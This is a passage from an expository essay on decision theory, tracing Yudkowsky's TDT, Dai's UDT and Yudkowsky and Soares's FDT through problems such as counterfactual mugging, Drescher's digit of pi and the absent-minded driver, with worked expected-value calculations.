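gene → desire for gum → output → chewing → risk of abscess

gene → risk of abscess

Here the gene is upstream of the output. Let g be the probability that the agent has the gene, given everything it knows about itself. Setting the output leaves g alone, so the risks of death are:

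Chew: 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g)

Don't chew: 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g)

Chewing lowers the risk by 0.03 + 0.07g, or between 3 and 10 percentage points, where g is the probability of having the gene. An EDT agent that ignores its own cravings uses a different g for each act. If 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers have the gene, it calculates a risk of 80.9% for chewing and 19.8% for abstaining, so it doesn't chew, even though chewing would lower its risk.

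This is a start on the problem that Drescher had left open. Act and outcome are correlated in both cases, but only the predictor has modelled the agent's reasoning, so a different output would have meant a different prediction but the same gene.

CDT also recommends chewing, but Yudkowsky objected that it relies on a false belief to do so. A CDT agent treats its act as independent of its desires, so it assigns itself the average chance of having the gene even when it craves gum. A TDT agent takes the craving into account at step 3, so its estimate of g is already high, and deciding to chew does not raise it further. TDT's procedure thus incorporates the reply that Ellery Eells made on behalf of EDT.

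Eells's reply, however, works only if the agent can notice its cravings, and the 2010 paper includes a case where it can't. In "Newcomb's Soda", experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Subjects who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. Of past subjects who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. An EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. But the subject has already drunk the soda, so eating vanilla earns $1,000 more whichever soda it was.

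If the soda is upstream of the output, the TDT agent eats vanilla. The soda case fits the theory less neatly than the gum case, though, because an agent whose tastes have changed without its knowledge doesn't know exactly which computation it is running, so it cannot complete step 3. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2009 that his formulation of the theory did not cover an agent unable to observe its own utility function.

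### A formula that refers to itself

With the notation tidied slightly, Yudkowsky's rule is to choose the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is the value of each. The arrow □→ means "if the first were true, the second would be". The probability is therefore the probability that outcome O would occur if the computation yielded A, given what the agent knows about everything else. CDT's formula has the same overall form but uses the physical act in place of the computation's output.

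"This computation" means the computation evaluating the formula, so the formula refers to its own result. Yudkowsky compared this to the diagonal method Kurt Gödel used to construct self-referring sentences. Without care, the reasoning would be circular. Suppose an agent can choose among several actions, where action 6 is worth 6 and action 7 is worth 7. After working out the value of action 7, the agent considers action 6 and reasons, "I always choose the best option, so if I chose action 6, it would have to be worth at least 7." This inference is valid given what the agent believes about itself, but its conclusion contradicts the fact that action 6 is worth 6.

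Cutting the arrows into the output node prevents this. In the hypothetical, the computation outputs action 6 without any cause, so the agent can't infer anything about what led to it. The cut also prevents a regress in which the agent would have to run the formula to predict the result of running it. Yudkowsky suggested that this may be why deliberation involves severed hypotheticals.

*Decision theory*, a LessWrong post of September 2009, describes an agent that intervenes at a different point in the causal network, by imagining that it sets its own "innards" to be of a certain sort. This agent also one-boxes, because its innards physically cause the prediction when the predictor scans its brain. But it would defect against a twin in another room in the prisoner's dilemma, because changing its own innards would not change hers. A TDT agent cooperates because its network includes a node for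 the computation the twins share, and both twins' acts depend on that node.

### What a CDT agent would sign

The argument about binding contracts showed that a CDT agent distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum problem in the same way as a TDT agent, if someone asks it before the prediction. It should then be willing to pay up to $979,000, the difference between the expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing, for a contract that binds it to one-box. It would want payment to sign a contract never to chew gum, because it would lose the protection that gum gives.

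Yudkowsky extended the argument to agents that can rewrite their own source code. He held that a CDT agent of this kind would turn itself into a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT". If it rewrote itself at 7am, it would adopt TDT for every case in which its code has a physical effect after 7am, and keep CDT for the others. It would then one-box if a predictor had scanned it at 7:01, but two-box if the scan had taken place at 6:59. The agent would never see a reason to revise this rule, even though the cutoff depends only on when it happened to consider the problem.

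A causal decision theorist can reply that the date matters because it determines what the agent could still affect. Parfit would say the same about dispositions, and the contract argument does not refute him. It does show that a CDT agent would not choose to remain a CDT agent. Yudkowsky called the need for precommitments a second-best solution that uses up resources, and his formula is meant to give an agent the benefits of a precommitment even if it has never made one.

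He claimed this advantage only for problems in which the agent's payoff depends on what it decides and not on the algorithm by which it decides. A comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a game outside that class. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against TDT programs, which are given your program's code but aren't told whether they are facing it or one another. If both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose you submit a CDT program, and each TDT program has an even chance of meeting another TDT program. Its expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Your program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5.

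Yudkowsky agreed that this was an interesting dilemma. He wondered whether the TDT programs might do better to defect whenever someone submits a CDT program, so that nobody has an incentive to submit one. The answer depends on which side's reasoning counts as coming first, a question he listed as an open problem.

### Facts the agent has already seen

TDT agents still learn from observation as usual, because the probabilities in the formula are conditional on what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. This might suggest that a TDT agent in Parfit's hitchhiker would refuse to pay the driver once it sees that it is in the city, as CDT and EDT agents do.

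Yudkowsky argued that step 5 would lead it to pay. The rescue depends on the computation's output through the driver's prediction, and the agent recalculates facts that depend on that output even if it already knows them. At the cash machine, it reasons that if it had decided not to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert. Refusing therefore still looks far worse than paying the fare, which is $100 in his version.

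TDT holds fixed any fact that does not depend on the computation's output. The result of a fair coin toss that has already happened is such a fact, so a TDT agent gives no weight to how things would have gone had the coin landed the other way. TDT therefore does not recommend paying in counterfactual mugging, which involves such a coin toss. The agent first uses its observations to narrow down which world it is in, then judges its output by how that whole world goes.

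### Drescher's digit of pi

An agent that recalculates facts it has already seen needs to know which of them depend on its output. Drescher had called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own efforts, but he pressed Yudkowsky on this point. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if, given what we already know, supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher argued in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) that this definition leads to wrong decisions.

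He adapted a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor uses an infallible simulation to learn whether the agent would take only the large box if it saw $1,000,000 there. She also picks a very distant digit of pi and computes whether it is zero. The agent knows which digit she picked but cannot calculate it, so it gives the digit a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor fills the large box if either the simulated agent one-boxes or the digit is zero, but not both.

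Now the agent sees $1,000,000 in the large box. It can infer that the digit is zero if it two-boxes and not zero if it one-boxes. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi therefore depends on the agent's choice. If the agent cares enough about the digit being zero, for example because of a large bet, it will two-box under TDT to make the digit zero.

Drescher's check was to imagine many agents facing the problem, each with its own digit. The digit is zero for about a tenth of the one-boxers and about a tenth of the two-boxers, so two-boxing does nothing for the bet. But one-boxers find the large box full 90% of the time, and two-boxers only 10%. If agents of both kinds take the usual $1,000 when the large box is empty, their average winnings apart from the bet are:

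One-boxers: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Two-boxers: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

*Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, a LessWrong post from March 2010, describes a simpler case of the same kind. Your friend Alpha has used a coin, or a distant digit of pi, to decide whether to put £1,000,000 in an envelope for you. A trustworthy predictor then offers you £10 and says she predicted that you would refuse it if and only if the envelope is full. Refusing would be good news, since it would indicate that the envelope is full, but Alpha's decision didn't depend on your choice, so refusing only loses you £10.

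Yudkowsky accepted that Drescher had found an unfinished part of the theory, and saw two ways to repair it. One was to work out which mathematical facts make which others true, so that an agent could tell what would change if a given fact were different. The other, which he preferred, was to separate what we learn by mathematical reasoning from what we learn by observation. The agent knows how its choice and the digit are related only because it has seen a box that depends on both. If the diagram has arrows to the box from both the choice and the digit, then changing the choice changes the box but not the digit, which is the right answer.

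Drescher doubted that anyone could keep what is learned by reasoning separate from what is learned by observation. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, it is unclear whether we have learned this by reasoning or by looking at a screen. The predictor could also tell the agent, as a piece of pure mathematics, that the laws and initial conditions of the universe lead to a full box. The agent could then face the same problem without looking at the box.

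Yudkowsky then proposed that whenever the agent's computation finishes running somewhere in the physical world, its result should be treated as a physical event, with later events following from it by ordinary causation. He admitted that this looked a bit ad hoc but pointed out that it solved another problem. Suppose you are told that you and "Agent X" will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and whoever told you may have simulated you both and compared the results. By the original definition, X's choice depends on yours, so you should cooperate. Under the new rule, your choice and X's both affect the comparison, but yours does not affect what is written on the paper.

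Drescher replied that this was circular, because the agent needs to know what depends on what before it can draw the arrows, and so cannot use the arrows to define dependence. He warned that the theory "gives wildly different answers" depending on how one settles what depends on what, and asked for a full statement of each repaired version. Yudkowsky said he could hope his rule was a special case of something more elegant, "but it would only be hope".

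Drescher also asked why anyone who could work out what follows from a mathematical "what if" would still need the causal network, since they could treat the whole situation as mathematics and ask directly what one-boxing would entail. Wei Dai, whose question had prompted Yudkowsky's first summary of TDT, commented that he had taken basically this approach in his own theory.

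## 2009 and 2010: updateless decision theory and one policy for every world

Dai's theory differs from TDT in a case where the agent already knows it has lost a coin toss. Vladimir Nesov described the case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post from March 2009. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and she asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, she would have given you $10,000, but only if she had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

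Nesov ruled out the usual reasons for paying. You learn about the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to commit yourself. You will never meet Omega again. Even if the universe branches into many versions, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so you can't console yourself that another you is collecting the prize. But compare the two policies by the odds before the toss:

Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

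Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Unlike Parfit's hitchhiker, who pays for a rescue she received, the payer here knows they will get nothing in return. Agents that follow CDT, EDT or TDT all refuse to pay.

### Should you pay?

One reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. A company sells a hundred lottery tickets at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. When only two are left, one of them the winner, the salesman comes to your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses. Most people would probably repay Bob, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers pointed out that Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth keeping, and that he would have handed over the winnings whether or not you were the sort of person to repay him. As with the hitchhiker, people's moral feelings may explain why they would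 pay.

Another reader argued from the kind of person you should want to be. Omega could just as easily have told you that the coin landed heads and that you get nothing, because she predicted you would refuse to pay. You would then wish you were someone who pays. Since both visits were equally likely, the reader concluded that you should want to be someone who pays, and so you should pay. Parfit accepted this kind of reasoning except for the last step, from what you should want to be to what you should do.

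Refusing to pay is harder to defend in a symmetric version of the problem. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who thinks only about the world she is in refuses each time, because paying now cannot affect what she would have done otherwise, and so she gains nothing. An agent who pays in both cases ends up $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands. Evaluating acts from inside the observed world can therefore cost an agent money in every world. This doesn't prove that you should pay in Nesov's original problem, where the person who pays loses money.

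The case for paying also depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. A comment under Nesov's post introduced "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone she predicts would refuse Omega. Let n be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so paying is better only if n is below about 33%. Defenders of paying replied that the problem stipulates Omega and gives no reason to expect No-mega. That seems fair, but if the agent may take Omega's existence into account before choosing a policy, it is unclear why it may not also take into account that the coin landed tails. Someone who evaluates policies by a prior needs a principled way to choose that prior, and Nesov's problem doesn't provide one.

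### Source code, inputs and world-programs

Dai started with puzzles about how to reason when several copies of you might exist. His August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* set out a general theory that recommends paying Omega. Others later called the theory updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code, S, and a string, X, containing all your memories and sensory data. You must return an output string, Y. Answering "run S" doesn't help, because the problem is to work out what S should be. So you consider what would follow if S, given the input X, returned Y instead of some other string Z.

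Any program that calls S with the input X will receive Y and carry on from there. The choice of Y also determines how a program runs if it never calls S but uses other code, S′, that always gives the same output as S. S′ might also match S only on some inputs, or return only the first part of S's output. A predictor's model of the agent is code of this kind.

Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent doesn't know which program it lives in, so it has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the complete histories of how they all run, E1, E2, E3 and so on. It chooses the Y that maximises

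Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) · U(E1, E2, E3, …)

The sum is over the possible combinations of histories. P_Y is the probability the agent assigns to each combination, supposing that S returns Y on input X. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U reduces to a weighted sum, and the weights serve as prior probabilities.

This formula does not use a causal network, so it has no arrows to cut. LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Soares as saying that Dai still prefers this approach to the causal graphs of Yudkowsky and Soares. But Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply P_Y, and did not specify how it would work. The subroutine therefore has to determine which facts depend on the agent's output, which was Drescher's question.

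### Why the agent need not discard worlds

An ordinary agent that observes X gives zero probability to every world in which it would not have observed X, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dai's agent does neither, but in most problems it acts as if it had done both.

To see why, suppose that world i has prior weight w_i, and that what happens there depends only on how S responds to the inputs it receives in that world. When the agent receives X, the worlds where S never receives X turn out the same whatever Y is, so they don't affect the comparison. The agent therefore only needs to compare the sum of w_i · u_i(Y) over the worlds where S does receive X. Scaling up the probabilities would multiply this sum by the same number for every Y, which wouldn't change which Y is best.

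Dai's example uses an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The policy with the best average score over every possible order of draws is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The AI starts at 5/10 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red. It learns from experience in the sense that its forecasts change with the draws, although nobody programmed it to update.

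The equivalence breaks down when events in one world depend on how S would respond to an input that it receives only in another. Counterfactual mugging has this structure, because on heads Omega acts on a prediction of what S returns when it learns of tails. Suppose the AI starts with $100 and the prediction is infallible:

| | Balance after tails | Balance after heads |
|---|---|---|
| S pays when told "tails" | $0 | $10,100 |
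| S refuses when told "tails" | $100 | $100 |

Paying averages $5,050 and refusing averages $100, so S pays. If Omega is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, paying is still better when q is above 50.5%.

The UDT agent can see that the coin landed tails, and it would bet on tails if you offered it a simple bet on the outcome. But it still cares about the heads world in proportion to that world's prior weight, and the agent's output affects what happens there. It acts as though it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make beforehand, without having to think of them in advance.

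Dai suggested that the list of worlds should by default include every mathematical structure, in case the physicist Max Tegmark is right that they all exist. He admitted that nobody knew how to reason well about unproved mathematical statements, or how to turn vague human preferences into preferences about programs.

### Choosing the whole map

In 2010 Dai found a mistake in his theory. When he worked through examples, he had looked for the best function from inputs to outputs and then applied it to the input the agent received. Under his written rule, though, the agent chose only the output for that input. He had assumed that choosing each output well would amount to choosing the whole function well.

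In his counterexample, Omega has copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing if they pick the same one.

If you are copy 1 and you follow the original rule, you need to know what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and you expect nothing whichever you pick. If it implies S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and you expect $10 whichever you pick. In both cases you are indifferent, so you might as well pick A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so neither of you gets anything.

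Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, has the agent set its input aside at first and compare all the complete maps from inputs to outputs:

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose, say, the map that gives A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. Each copy looks up its own number in the map only after that choice.

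The original rule could work if the agent's mathematical intuition already treated copy 2's answer as B whatever copy 1 did, but then the intuition would have solved the problem before the agent applied the rule. The corrected rule doesn't depend on the intuition being right in this way, but following it literally takes a lot of computation. Two options and ten possible inputs already give 1,024 maps, and there would be far more than ten inputs because X is supposed to contain everything the agent remembers and perceives.

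Dai also took the example as evidence against a hope he and others had held, that agents with different code and different goals could reach a fair agreement just by reasoning about how their choices are logically related. If such reasoning can't coordinate even two copies of one agent, it probably can't bring such different agents to a fair agreement.

### The absent-minded driver

An older puzzle suggests that following a policy chosen in advance can agree with the local standpoint, even though it seems to deny it. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagined a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he must leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth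 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

Suppose he can't randomise. "Always exit" takes him to the disastrous area, so he plans to continue at every junction and sleep in the motel. Then he reaches a junction. Given his plan, he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving the motorway now seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is better than the 1 he gets by continuing. He wants to change his plan, even though his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach a junction. But if he is the kind of driver who exits, he must be at the first junction, so he should continue, which was his original plan.

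Now let him continue with probability p at each junction. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A coin toss at each junction would give him 1.25.

When he arrives at a junction, how likely is he to be at the first one? He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. The weights are therefore 1 to 2/3, which makes the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. Suppose he thinks about this one turn and takes it for granted that he will continue with probability 2/3 at any other junction:

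Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar. (The figure is 8/5 and not 4/3 because it is an average over visits to junctions, and a trip on which he gets past the first junction contributes two visits.)

The driver goes wrong if he imagines changing his behaviour at both junctions while keeping his beliefs about where he is. If he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first junction and 2/5 to being at the second, he would then want to continue with a probability p of only 1/3. But a driver who did that would reach the second junction less often, so he would have to revise his beliefs, and then his plan again. His beliefs and plan agree only when p is 4/9, which gives an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19. Letting his beliefs vary with p doesn't solve the problem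 either, because he then counts the payoff from a trip through both junctions twice and favours a p of about 0.53.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes the one-turn-at-a-time test, but they did not think this settled the matter. They thought it reasonable for a driver to treat his other choices as fixed, but also reasonable for him to expect to repeat whatever he decides now. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the two stages differ but do not conflict.

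Dai was puzzled by this approach and asked, in a LessWrong post of September 2009 also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, why the driver shouldn't simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each junction, and carry it out. The UDT solution does this. Dai wrote the trip as a short program that calls S up to twice with random inputs, and S does best by exiting on a third of the inputs. If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to continue, but neither continuing nor exiting passes the junction test. Dai still wasn't wholly satisfied with his own solution, because the agent never uses the probability of being at the first junction, and it seems odd that such a natural question should have no bearing on what to do.

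### When the plan and the local choice agree

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, generalised the result in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the world moves from one state to another, and at each step the agent makes an observation and acts on the basis of that observation alone. "Cartesian" means that the agent is separate from the world and affects it only through its actions. Utility depends only on the final state, and Taylor assumed that the expected number of steps is finite.

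The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a rule about where an agent should think it is. In Taylor's setting, the agent weights each state that fits its observation by the number of times it expects to be there, as the driver did with 1 and 2/3. A policy is "CDT+SIA" if every action the agent sometimes takes under it is the best one by those weights, assuming the agent changes only this one act and follows the same policy everywhere else.

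The proof considers a slight change of policy. Suppose that on a certain observation the agent takes action a slightly more often and action b slightly less often. Per unit of probability shifted, its expected utility changes at the rate

Σ F(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

The sum runs over the states s that produce the observation. F(s) is the expected number of visits to s, and Q(s, a) is the expected utility of doing a there once and then going back to the policy. Apart from a constant factor, the sum is how much better a looks than b to a CDT agent with SIA probabilities. If a looks better and the agent sometimes does b, shifting slightly towards a would improve the policy, so the policy is not optimal. For the driver, if a is continuing and b is exiting, the sum is (4 − 3p) + p(1 − 4), or 4 − 6p. This is the slope of 4p − 3p², the value of his plan, and it is zero at p = 2/3.

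The converse fails because small changes, one observation at a time, may not lead to the best policy. If the driver instead gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end of the road, his best policy is always to continue, which earns 2. But suppose his policy is always to exit. He is then certainly at the first junction, and if he continued just this once, he would exit at the next and get 0. So he exits and gets 1. A driver who continues with probability 1/4 also passes the test, since he is indifferent at every junction, but his expected payoff is 7/8, the lowest of any policy. Taylor compared the situation to a game between players who share a goal but can get stuck in a bad equilibrium because no player can improve the result alone.

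Caspar Oesterheld replied with a similar result for EDT. An EDT driver treats his choice as evidence about what he does at both junctions, so he would double-count if he used SIA. Oesterheld instead has him divide the probability of each trip equally among the junctions on it. The value of his choice is then 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. This works when the agent has only one possible observation. With several, Oesterheld's EDT agent can also end up with a suboptimal policy.

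Taylor's theorem also covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, provided the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, Omega asks the real agent for $100. If it lands heads, she runs a copy, tells it the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. An agent who hears the request can't tell whether it is the real agent or the copy, so it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If it is the copy, paying wins $10,000 for the real agent, and if it is the real agent, paying loses $100. The expected gain from paying is $4,950, so even a CDT agent will pay.

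This brings the two standpoints much closer, but only for predictors of that kind. Nesov required only that Omega know what you would do. If Omega found out by proving a theorem about your source code, there would be no copy of you that you might turn out to be, and a CDT agent would refuse again. Taylor did not know how to extend the result to cases such as those where the agent simulates the predictor.

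A comment on the theorem pointed out that several policies can pass the local test, and some policies that are worse by the prior can look better to an agent who has already made an observation. Defending the UDT policy on the grounds that it does best by the prior would then be circular. The commenter thought there were better reasons for it, for example, that an agent who follows it will never want to rewrite itself or hide evidence from itself. Someone who takes the local standpoint could accept both points and conclude only that UDT is a good thing to build into a machine.

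### Caring about "me, here"

The CDT agent in the previous example paid because the copy wanted the real agent to have the money. Suppose instead that each of them cares only about what happens to itself, and that the copy ceases to exist once it has answered:

Cares about the real agent's money: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950

Cares only about itself: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50

The self-centred agent has the same beliefs but refuses. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to it, because its utility depends on which participant it is as well as on how the process ends. Philosophers call such values *indexical*, after words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who says them, where and when.

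Dai took up the problem in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). A selfish agent might care only about its own perceptions, or it might start out caring about everyone and, with each new observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Both agents refuse to pay Omega, and both would want to rewrite themselves if they thought about the choice beforehand. In a comment, Dai gave an example that needs no predictor. You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Beforehand, you have no reason to favour either copy, so you hope the chooser will give the other copy two units. Once the copies exist, a selfish chooser takes the one unit for itself.

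A UDT agent can be partial to someone if its utility function contains a detailed description of that person. Its preferences then stay the same whatever it observes, and it pays Omega. Dai doubted that human selfishness works like this, because nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. One reader suggested that a brain needs only a pointer, like a number in a computer's memory that gives a file's location on that computer's disk. That plausibly explains how people can be selfish, but it doesn't help UDT. The same number on another computer would point to a different file, just as "me" refers to a different person when a copy of you uses it.

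Dai could not decide what people should do about this. They might freeze their present selfish values into a fixed description. They might regard the narrowing of their concern as a mistake and undo it, but anyone who undid it all the way back to before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Or they might keep a decision theory they know to be inconsistent, to avoid becoming too alien.

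Twelve years later, Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) listed indexical values first among its open problems. He wrote that UDT "solves" the problem only by assuming that the agent has no such values. This assumption is built into the utility function, which takes only complete histories of worlds as input, and these don't specify which person in them is you. By then he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

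A reply to that post compared the conflict between copies to the conflict between a person tonight and the same person tomorrow morning, and argued that rational agents should be able to negotiate a single set of values. That could work before the copying, when both future copies stand to gain from a deal. Afterwards, the copy with the choice already has what it wants, and the other has nothing to offer. Asking the first copy to honour a deal it would have made but never did is much like asking it to pay Nesov's mugger.

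## 2015 to 2020: subjunctive dependence and the formula of functional decision theory

TDT and UDT both leave open Drescher's question of which facts depend on an agent's output. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares named this kind of dependence "subjunctive dependence" and based functional decision theory on it. That year's conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents the theory as a successor to TDT and a generalisation of UDT.

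### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6,288 and 1,048. If you see one display 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. Their answers have to match unless one of them makes an error, for example because a cosmic ray struck a circuit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function.

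Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a shared cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some causes, such as the history of arithmetic, but if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still give the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist as objects in their own right.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe in Paris who watches one calculator and writes down what it displays. Her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. They conclude that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. But the scribe may know no arithmetic, so she isn't computing the sum as a second calculator would. The example relies on a looser idea than the definition, namely that one thing would differ if another did.

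Correlation is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink, and one in Tokyo happens to be pink too. Had the scribe picked a green one, her choice would have made no difference to the colour of the machine in Tokyo.

When a CDT agent considers an act, she imagines changing the act and whatever it causes. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision function and whatever subjunctively depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If "the" appears twenty times on a page, those are twenty tokens of one type. A CDT agent varies a token, her own act on this occasion, while an FDT agent varies the type, so every instance of the output changes at once.

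MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, illustrate the difference with two agents whose identical source code must be compiled into a working program. An agent could imagine changing the compiled result only on its own machine, which would leave the other agent unchanged. An FDT agent instead imagines changing how the code compiles everywhere, which would change both agents.

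### The two formulas

With the notation slightly tidied, Yudkowsky and Soares define the two theories like this:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what. V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar. "Argmaxₐ" gives the act a that maximizes this expected value. The do operator is Pearl's, as before.

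A CDT agent's graph contains only causal arrows. An FDT agent's graph also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, with arrows to whatever depends on them. One stands for the output of her own decision function, and she sets that variable, whereas a CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act.

The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who observes x rules out every world in which she observes something else. An FDT agent uses x to find the right variable to set, because her function's outputs for x and y are separate variables. This leads to surprising advice when Newcomb's boxes are transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy, as in Dai's UDT 1.1. They say choosing a policy matters only in certain problems with several agents, and Dai's two numbered copies seem to be an example.

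The quotation marks in the FDT formula show that the agent is setting a variable in her model, not the function itself. The variable's name refers to the model P and G, which contains the variable. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this self-reference is harmless, though it may seem to require the model to contain a copy of itself, which contains another copy, and so on. The agent can have a variable for her function's output without knowing its value, just as you can write "let n be the millionth digit of pi" without calculating it. And a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Similarly, a program can print its own source code by storing a template of its text with a gap in it, then filling the gap with the template.

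FDT is still a theory of maximising expected utility. The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, proved in 1999 that agents who satisfy certain axioms will maximise expected utility, but the theorem does not specify how they should imagine the results of their options. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT and CDT differ only on this point. If the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend the same act.

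### Newcomb's problem and the nearly certain agent

For Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent's graph has the same shape as the TDT agent's, with arrows from the output of her decision function to both her act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" is therefore worth $990,000 and setting it to "two boxes" is worth $11,000, so she takes one box.

She can follow this reasoning herself, so she is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. She still shouldn't take the extra $1,000, because to consider taking it she has to imagine her function returning "two boxes". The predictor modelled that function, so she doesn't hold the prediction fixed, and in this hypothetical the predictor has probably left box B empty.

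A causal decision theorist will answer that two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever box B contains. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this comparison changes the act while holding the function's output fixed, which is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3,159 while 6,288 + 1,048 is still 7,336. They point out that each way of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. By EDT's hypotheticals, for example, giving up smoking "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats dominance as an independent argument for CDT, but it doesn't show that FDT's hypotheticals are the right ones.

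### Predictors, lesions and eye colour

Newcomb's predictor might model the agent in its head, in notes or in a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the model is perfect, the two always give the same answer, like the calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent has, in effect, a "twin" in the predictor's mind. An imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. The lesion, by contrast, causes cancer through a process that doesn't compute the agent's decision. The FDT agent's graph for the smoking problem therefore has an arrow from her function's output to smoking, but none to cancer.

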